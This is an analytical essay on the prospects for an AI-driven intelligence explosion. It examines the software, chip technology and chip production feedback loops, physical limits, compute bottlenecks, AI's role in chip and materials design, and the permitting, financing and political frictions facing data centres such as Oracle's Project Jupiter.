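Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides this process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

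| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²- to 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on earth |

The chances are rough judgements about each loop on its own, once AI does all the work in it, and they leave out regulation and war. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

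Whether a loop accelerates depends on the returns to research. Suppose doubling all the research done so far brings r doublings of output, and AI research grows in proportion to output. Each doubling of output then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 for software, so each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and after six doublings progress is twice as fast. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, and after four doublings progress is half as fast. The range around the estimate, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both acceleration and slowdown.

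### How the physical limits were estimated

The room for improvement in the table is in effective compute, the amount of calculation adjusted for how well software uses it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, build up the figure for chip technology from Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. The limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and gives back one, so it loses 8 bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps, they assume 10 erasures per operation:

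3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

Current chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional silicon could improve only about 200-fold. The remaining factor of 15,000 would need a new kind of device.

Ten erasures per operation is probably too few for ordinary logic gates. The minimum that Tye and colleagues give for 32-bit arithmetic implies about 1,000 erasures. If erasures grow with the square of the bit length, an 8-bit operation needs about 60, which reduces the room for improvement to about 500,000-fold. Circuits that avoid erasing bits could in principle improve by more than the estimates based on either ten or 60 erasures.

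The software estimate starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and colleagues assumed in February 2025 that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. They multiplied that ratio by another 10⁴ to 10¹² because a program could learn from better data than people do and use better methods than the brain. The product is 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, with a midpoint of 10¹³ on a logarithmic scale.

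The estimate's starting point now looks high. A 100-megawatt training run, about the largest known in August 2026, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days on Nvidia's B200 chips. If a model trained with that many operations matched the best humans, software would have about 300 times less room to improve than the estimate implies.

The limit on chip production is energy. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power on earth could increase the total energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. But if the starting point is all the energy people use today, about 20 terawatts, the solar panels would have to capture more than half of the sunlight that reaches the earth's surface.

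These limits are too distant to matter much over the next ten years. At the past rate of improvement, even the 200-fold gain in silicon would take about two decades, so the delays in each loop matter more for now.

### Could software advance on a fixed number of chips?

The software loop has the shortest delay, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. If chip supply stopped growing, AI could keep improving quickly only if more research labour could make up for the experiments that researchers couldn't run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for evidence of whether it could in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

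Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, firms should have bought far more of it per employee. In the baseline estimate they did, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a firm uses six times as much compute per employee.

The result reverses if progress requires experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each computing operation became cheaper. When compute is counted in these experiments, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

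Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity above 1, software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware as long as the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps total research effort. Progress could then explode only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could have set off the same explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

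The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which makes the second estimate especially weak. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The error would not change the elasticity if the assumed ratio were off by the same factor every year, but it would if that factor shifted over time.

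Whether AI can ease this bottleneck depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI became steadily better than people at using them to predict how a method would work at full scale, the same chips would support more useful experiments each year.

### Models of self-improvement from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, multiplies three links in the software loop. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

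return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The last link is about 6.5 when capability is measured on Epoch AI's index. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between the scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the higher-scoring Opus 4.8.

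The best available evidence for the middle link is a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, the loop would be too weak to sustain itself. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would make it weaker still, but the benefit per point appears to be rising.

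The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the survey figure. With a tenfold improvement, the highest estimate the September paper cites, it falls to 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough.

In the September model, bottlenecks weaken the middle link. The model also allows for a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and developers spend it on chips and data.

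Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that acceleration requires AI to become able to do a larger share of research tasks while also needing less compute for each task. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. If it only learns more tasks, a fixed number of chips is spread across more work, leaving less compute for each task.

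Each kind of progress needs a return above 1. Tadepalli's estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. That figure is probably too high as an overall probability, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, the shortage Whitfill and Wu examined. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is poorly known. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth.

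Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the whole economy, investment can buy more and better chips, but fast expansion costs more and hardware efficiency has limits. How much AI could relax those constraints depends on how much it can help with real hardware.

### What AI has done in chip design

The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which is meant for running language models rather than training them. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. It attributes the speed partly to its own models and partly to the expertise of its partner, Broadcom. Tom's Hardware calls that extremely fast for a custom chip but found it unclear whether the companies had used AI extensively. Nobody has separated AI's contribution from Broadcom's.

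AI-assisted design improved one type of multiplier by 56% over a human design but reduced the area of the matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, by only 10%, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. If those units fill half the chip, that saves 5% of its area. Logic was about 13% of the component cost of an AI chip in 2025, so the saving would be less than 1% of that cost.

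AI made a larger difference to the software that runs on the chip. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that an internal AI system wrote versions of two important routines that ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by experts. Faster software like this needs no new factory and can also speed up chips already installed.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip performs 13.4 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second at 700 watts, or about 19 trillion per joule, twice as many as Nvidia's B200. But Nvidia's Rubin, made with the same generation of transistors as Jalapeño, performs 15 to 19 trillion per joule, based on figures in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). In tests on several open models, OpenAI's chip still produced more text per unit of electricity than Nvidia's. Much of that advantage comes from the simpler layout of its memory and wiring, which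 OpenAI has not said was invented by AI.

The nine months are also a small part of the whole project. Shan and colleagues date the start of work to mid-2024 and tape-out to November 2025, and expect most of the production at the end of 2027, about 42 months after the start. Even if AI had halved the design stage from 18 months to nine, it would have shortened the project by only 18%, from 51 months to 42. The finished chips also need 3-nanometre wafers, advanced packaging and the newest HBM, all of which AI companies already compete for.

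Other examples also show real but narrow gains. Google has used AlphaChip, a program that arranges blocks of circuits, for three generations of its AI processors. Critics argued that conventional software arranged them as well or better, and the Google researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not trained the program beforehand, as its method requires. ArchAgent, a system from Berkeley, took two days to design a rule for what a processor keeps in its fast memory that beat the best earlier rule by 5.3%. On a test that engineers had already studied heavily, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*.

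The company Architect Labs has gone furthest in handing chip design to AI. After two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, AI designed and checked the circuits in under two weeks. But no factory has made the chip. The design runs only on reprogrammable hardware, and its advantage over an Nvidia product is a projection.

Designing a chip faster helps little if the chip contains a mistake. WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* reports that only 5% of respondents to a 2026 industry survey said their chip had worked the first time it was manufactured, down from 14.4% in 2024. Chips have become more complex, and the scientist who leads the survey warned against blaming a single cause, but there is no sign that AI tools have made first attempts more reliable. Wang (2026) points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that an AI that misunderstands a requirement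 can write a circuit and a test that share the misunderstanding, so the faulty circuit passes.

### New crystals, or old ones?

A better material could improve a transistor, a battery or a magnet in ways that a better circuit design cannot. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME program had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which should be stable. Stable here means that the crystal could not release energy by breaking down into other known compounds. The calculation does not show how to make the crystal or what it could be used for. Two materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Thousands of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements, which rules out most uses.

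The same year, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its A-Lab, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that none of them was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds whose structures differed slightly from the predicted ones. The predictions gave each metal its own positions in the crystal, but in the real material two metals often share the same positions at random. The robots did make samples without a person at the bench, but the software could not reliably identify them.

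Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, designs crystals to have a requested property. Researchers asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured stiffness was 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the target. A chemist then pointed out that the material appeared to match a compound that was described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data.

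AI may still be useful for finding materials, but these disputes show that its predictions have far outpaced reliable tests, which are harder to do in large numbers for crystals than for proteins.

### One battery material from prediction to factory

Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to look for a solid electrolyte, the layer that carries charge through a solid-state battery. They generated 32 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. AI models picked out about 500,000 that should be stable. Further predictions and conventional physics simulations reduced these to 18 promising new materials, all in about 80 hours. The laboratory made one group of them, chlorides of sodium, lithium and yttrium that need up to 70% less lithium than comparable materials. The project produced a small working battery within nine months of starting.

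The table lists the steps such a material must go through. The times for the later steps are typical of new battery materials, because no manufacturer is known to produce this one in volume.

| Step | Time | Does AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing candidates | 80 hours | Yes, greatly |
| Making samples and a first battery | Months | Somewhat, by suggesting recipes |
| Testing how long batteries last | Months to years | Yes, by predicting failure early |
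| Going from grams to tonnes | Years | Little so far |
| Building a factory and satisfying customers | Years | Little so far |

AI can speed up testing. In 2020, researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute compared 224 ways of charging a battery quickly. Charging each battery until it wore out would have taken more than 500 days. The researchers cut this to 16 days by training a model to predict a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges and using another program to choose which methods to test next. This approach works best for familiar types of battery, because the model needs examples of how they fail.

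Most of the time needed to bring a new battery material into use comes after its discovery. Japanese researchers reported one of the leading sulfide electrolytes in 2011, and China is aiming for the first large-scale use of solid-state batteries by 2030, 19 years later. An AI that had found the material instantly would have saved none of those years. To shorten that period, it would have to help engineers make thin, even layers, keep moisture out and stop the layers from separating as the battery charges and discharges.

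Forethought accepts that basic materials science can take a very long time to improve chips, but considers it a smaller source of progress than chip design and ASML's research. It expects the faster loops to come first and produce AI that can shorten the slower ones. AI has already sped up battery testing, but a factory that makes electrolytes by the tonne still has to be built, supplied and debugged.

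## Why social and economic pressures upset the forecasts

Forecasts of AI progress often assume that developers will get the permits, land and loans that factories and data centres need in addition to equipment. In New Mexico, Oracle and its partners have spent most of 2026 trying to get permission to bring fuel to one of the largest AI data centres under construction.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle will rent the Project Jupiter site in Doña Ana County, in southern New Mexico, and run AI hardware there for OpenAI. The developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion in four buildings, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have as much computing power as 5.1 million H100 processors.

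The developers decided to generate electricity on site and first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators. In April, Oracle (2026) announced that it would instead use up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. The gas would come through the 17-mile Green Chile pipeline, which would cost about $60 million. KANW's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026) gives its capacity as 400,000 dekatherms a day, or about 4.9 gigawatts of heat. If the fuel cells turn half of that into electricity, the pipeline could supply about 2.4 gigawatts. The plan needed no new invention, and the pipeline would cost less than 0.04% of the $165 billion.

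Most of the Green Chile pipeline's route crosses federal and private land. The Bureau of Land Management cut its environmental review from about a year to 14 days and approved the section on federal land, according to Construction Owners' *BLM expedites Green Chile pipeline review*. But 0.63 miles of the route cross land that the state holds in trust, New Project Media's *RISK* reports. Stephanie Garcia Richard, the elected commissioner in charge of that land, refused access in March and again in July. She wrote that the pipeline would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and objected to the project's emissions and water use. In August the company moved the pipeline's expected opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027.

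On 24 September, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, a force majeure notice, the kind Qatar's gas company used during the helium shortage. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the report that day, according to Singh's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. Blue Owl then confirmed the notice to CNBC but said it did not change the financial commitments to the project, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Oracle shares fell 5% over New Mexico data center cost concerns*. Oracle reportedly wants to postpone payments if the site fails to open in 2028, but says the project is on schedule. The notice therefore shows that Oracle took the risk of a delay seriously, but not that it expects the project to fail.

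The disputes have since spread beyond the pipeline. In October, Oracle proposed connecting the project to the local utility, El Paso Electric, for late construction work, testing and emergency backup. Doña Ana County had approved $165 billion in bonds for the project in September 2025, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026). Its commissioners have now voted 5–0 to authorise a notice that the grid connection might breach the bond agreement, according to Willis's *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice* (2026).

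Oracle also revised the fuel cell design and said the change would cut emissions by about 35%. In early November the state and the developers asked to postpone a December hearing on the air permit so that officials had time to review the changes. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing* (2026) reports that the buildings already standing had no power, and that Deb Haaland, the governor-elect, plans to pause large data centre development on her first day in office.

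The emissions estimate for the air permit comes from a test of a single 65-kilowatt fuel cell, multiplied by 37,800. One reasonable objection is that one cell may not be typical of thousands. An opponent's lawyer made a weaker objection, warning that the multiplication could magnify a small mistake almost 40,000-fold, but a measurement that is 1% too low makes the total only 1% too low.

On 1 December, KRWG's *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reported that Oracle had raised its offer to the county. The offer includes $540 million in electricity bill credits over 18 years. Commissioners are due to vote on the grid connection on 8 December.

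### How much planned capacity will open

Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned data centre capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. The Bloomberg figure mentioned earlier, that close to half of the American data centres planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation, measures something different because it includes data centres that open late but still add capacity. Epoch AI's projections include only sites under construction, so they leave out the most speculative plans as well as real projects that haven't started construction.

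Estimates also depend on which proposals count as plans. According to the Russian-language article *Oracle стал возить газ на грузовиках к ИИ-дата-центрам* (2026), Denmark's grid operator stopped accepting applications for new connections when its queue reached about 60 gigawatts, while the country's electricity demand peaks at 7 gigawatts. Most of the projects in that queue could not be built. In the United States, The Week reports, first-time developers account for almost half of the planned capacity, and they may find it harder than Google or Amazon to get loans and equipment.

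A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. If AI companies need 24 gigawatts in a year and developers plan 48, half of the plans can fail without slowing AI. Failed plans matter when a company has already bought the chips. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg columnist quoted by The Week, warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centres can hold. That had not happened on a large scale by October, when TSMC was satisfied with its customers' progress. But the chips on order for 2027 and 2028 need far more data centres.

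Lists of stalled projects can also overstate lost capacity, because some of it may be built elsewhere. Google has had to halt work on two data centres in Finland while officials review their environmental impact. If Google puts the same chips in another country, the world loses little computing power.

### What Epoch AI forecast in 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and six years of growth at that rate would bring the figure to about 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

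| Limit | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

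The power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips with 27 megawatts of power capacity. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, calculating with shorter numbers to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving the run with about 200 times the power demand of Llama 3.1, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

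Latency is the time data takes to pass through a model's layers and between processors. Training handles text in batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before it. If a model has 1,000 layers and each adds 400 microseconds, a batch takes at least 0.4 seconds. A nine-month training run could then process about 60 million batches. With 60 million tokens in each, the model could train on 3.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would have 1.8 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training it would take about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Larger batches or faster connections would raise this limit, but more chips would not.

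Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations was likely to be feasible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chips. It considered power easier to expand than chip production, because fewer companies control the latter. It did not try to settle whether anyone would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a run.

Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, reached a similar conclusion about feasibility and said more about what could disrupt the trend. It listed the most likely causes as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. The first three would probably slow growth, and the last could speed it up.

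### How the forecasts compare with late 2026

The supply of power and chips has grown faster than Epoch AI expected, but the largest known training run is behind the trend. The American figure below assumes that the United States has half of the world's AI data centre capacity and this capacity grows 1.8-fold in 2026, the rate calculated earlier.

| Quantity | Forecast | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
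| Largest site | 1–5 gigawatts by 2030 | About 1.2 gigawatts |
| Power for American AI data centres | About 30 gigawatts by 2030 | About 27 gigawatts by the end of the year |
| Growth in installed computing power | 2.3-fold a year | 2.6-fold in the latest year measured |
| Largest training run | 8 × 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, if on trend | About 3 × 10²⁶ |

The 2024 analysis underestimated AI's share of new power because its forecast was based partly on the plans of electricity companies, which expected data centres to grow by 10–17% a year. These companies had not yet seen how much AI developers would pay, or how many would build their own power plants.

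The New Carlisle site alone has about ten times the power that the largest known training run used, so a lack of power does not explain why that run is so small. Developers may have trained larger models in secret, or they may have chosen to use their chips for experiments, reasoning and paying customers. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2030, training runs would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from the largest known run. That is slightly slower than the growth since 2020, so the forecast could still come true.

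The 2025 update was too cautious about AI capabilities. It said that AI did not yet improve with scale on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991. Forecasting chips and power correctly would not have been enough to predict this proof.

### Lenders and investors

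A developer usually borrows to build a data centre and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. If the site opens late, interest builds up while no rent comes in. Jupiter has $18 billion of debt, so at an assumed 7% interest, a six-month delay costs $630 million, about ten times the price of the pipeline. That debt was already trading at stressed levels before the force majeure notice, which means investors doubted they would get all their money back. Such doubts make later loans more expensive, even for projects with no permit problems.

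In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of their data centre in Abilene, Texas, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that Meta then considered leasing the site, with help from Nvidia. Financing problems can therefore change who gets the computing power without reducing the total.

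Investors can also react strongly to minor news. Oracle's shares fell in December 2025 when it confirmed that Blue Owl would not put money into a data centre in Michigan, although the financing was largely on course, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025). By late September 2026 the shares had lost more than 55% in a year, as Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels* reports. The industry's computing power kept growing throughout, so trouble at one heavily indebted company has not stopped the expansion. A loss of confidence in all AI companies at once would be much more serious, because none could take over another's sites.

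### Trade policy

A government can almost immediately stop finished products from reaching their intended buyers, as the United States did in 2025 with the H20 chips that Nvidia had made for China. A forecast based on factory capacity would have counted those chips in the supply.

Jupiter's fuel cells carry a similar risk. KRWG reports that their manufacturer, Bloom Energy, depends on China for scandium, which is one of the seven rare earths that need a Chinese export licence. Opponents of the project have asked whether Bloom can get enough scandium, though they have not shown that licensing has delayed any fuel cells. Oracle avoided the long queue for turbines by replacing them with fuel cells, but those depend on a material that China can stop exporting.

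### Opposition from neighbours and voters

Five hundred American towns have blocked data centres, according to The Next Web. Residents commonly object to higher electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water use. A company refused by one town can still build elsewhere, and SpaceX has gone further by moving a boundary.

Earlier in 2026, SpaceX offered the city of Brownsville, Texas, $220 million for water projects and asked it to remove 444 acres from the city limits. FOX 26 Houston's *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed* reports that SpaceX wanted a quick decision and said it would otherwise go elsewhere. Brownsville agreed, and the neighbouring town of Starbase, where most residents work for SpaceX, annexed the land. SpaceX now plans to build a $24 billion data centre and gas plant there. Brownsville imposed a 90-day pause on data centres in November, after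 it had given up control of the land.

State politicians are harder to avoid. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against approving new data centres until the legislature passes stronger protections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*. If several large states paused approvals, companies would have fewer places to build.

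Officials disagree about whether to slow construction. In Arizona, the attorney general asked Cochise County to delay its vote on a SpaceX data centre that she says could use nearly 20% of the state's power supply. The county's supervisors refused, accused her of meddling and pointed to the promised construction jobs, according to KJZZ's *Cochise County supervisors reject AG Mayes' request* (2026). The county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December. Even if it approves the project, the site will eventually need new power lines. SunZia, a 550-mile line that crosses the same region, took two decades to get permits and build, the Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX data center near Willcox eyes solar, wind power, utility executive says* reports.

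### When demand brings out new supply

Shortages also lead buyers to pay for supplies that were previously too expensive. Oracle trucked compressed gas to a data centre near Salt Lake City for more than a year while a pipeline was under construction. It is considering the same for Project Jupiter, according to *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026).

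Trucked gas costs about four times as much as gas at the trading hub. One large trailer holds enough to run a 100-megawatt site for about 40 minutes. If gas costs $3.50 a dekatherm at the hub and the generators are 50% efficient, trucking adds about $60 million a year to the site's costs. That is about 7% of the yearly cost of running an AI data centre that size, so an operator whose chips would otherwise sit idle would gladly pay it.

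But a 100-megawatt site needs 36 trailers a day. Under the revised design, Jupiter's fuel cells would produce about 1,600 megawatts, which would take 576 trailers a day, or one every two and a half minutes. Trucks could get the first part of Jupiter running, but they would be a poor substitute for the pipeline once Jupiter reached full size.

Larger supplies take longer to arrive. The company behind the Green Chile pipeline also plans a much longer one from Texas to Phoenix to serve data centres, according to KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026). Over many years, large orders can make a technology cheaper, as happened with batteries. Forecasters will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about the long run if they assume a fixed supply, and will be too optimistic about next year if they assume that money solves every shortage.

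### Combining the chances

Suppose a data centre needs five things: chips, a building, electrical equipment, fuel and a permit. Each is 90% likely to arrive on time. If the five are independent, the chance that all arrive on time is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

If a developer needs five inputs, each 90% likely to arrive on time, and their delays are independent, the chance of opening late is about two in five. But delays are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event, such as a financial crisis, that delays all five inputs. For each input to remain 90% likely to arrive on time overall, it must be 94.7% likely to do so when there is no such event, because 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.9. If delays are otherwise independent, the chance that all five arrive on time is then 0.95 × 0.947⁵, or about 72%.

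Substitutes also raise the chance of success. If a developer can replace a late input half the time, the chance of meeting each need is 95%, and the chance of meeting all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

| Assumption | Chance of opening on time |
|---|---|
| Independent delays, no substitutes | 59% |
| A 5% chance that everything is late together | 72% |
| Independent delays, substitutes that work half the time | 77% |
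| Shared delays, with substitutes for all other delays | 83% |
| Delays that only ever happen together | 90% |

Shared causes of delay improve the odds that any one data centre opens on time, but they make bad years worse for the industry. If delays were independent, about 59 out of 100 data centres would open on time in a typical year. With the 5% shared risk, about 76 would open on time in most years, but in one year out of 20 none would.

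Jupiter's substitutes are also less independent than those in the example. Many of the same groups oppose the pipeline, the air permit and the grid connection, and the county has to vote on the connection. A developer who treated these as independent chances of success would be too confident.

Epoch AI's 2024 model allowed for links of this kind. For instance, it assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest in one will invest in the other. It also assumed a positive correlation between training time and growth in power, which looks wrong. The reason given was that developers short of power will train for longer, but that implies a negative correlation. Correcting this would narrow the range of likely outcomes, since longer training would make up for slow growth in power.

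### Friction and competition

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that even if the data centres open on time, people have to change how they work before AI has much effect. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Their claim is mainly about the use of AI, so faster chip production would not refute it.

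In drug development, for example, Epoch AI pointed out in its 2025 update that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 was already in development in 2025. Under current rules, even a perfect drug designed by AI in 2026 would have to go through trials before approval.

The opposing view is that competition overcomes this kind of friction. Companies that adopt AI quickly could take customers from those that don't, and governments that fear falling behind other countries could relax their rules. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could do even a fraction of their work would justify investing trillions of dollars. In its 2025 update, Epoch AI expected strong incentives to overcome whatever slows physical research.

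The building of data centres is good evidence for this view. A federal agency cut a year-long review to two weeks, Meta was ready to consider the site that OpenAI gave up, and SpaceX aims to build 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027 alone, according to Tom's Hardware. But competition has also led companies to build so much so quickly that data centres became an election issue, and voters in New Mexico and Texas have chosen governors who want to slow construction.

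Competition should have less effect where customers cannot easily switch or where every rival must follow the same rule. A software company that ignores AI can lose its customers within a year or two, but a drug company cannot beat its rivals by skipping trials, because regulators would not let it sell the drug. If competition is the stronger force, software, advertising and online services should reorganise around AI soon after it can do the work, and hospitals and courts much later. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, even software companies will take years to make use of what their AI models can already do.
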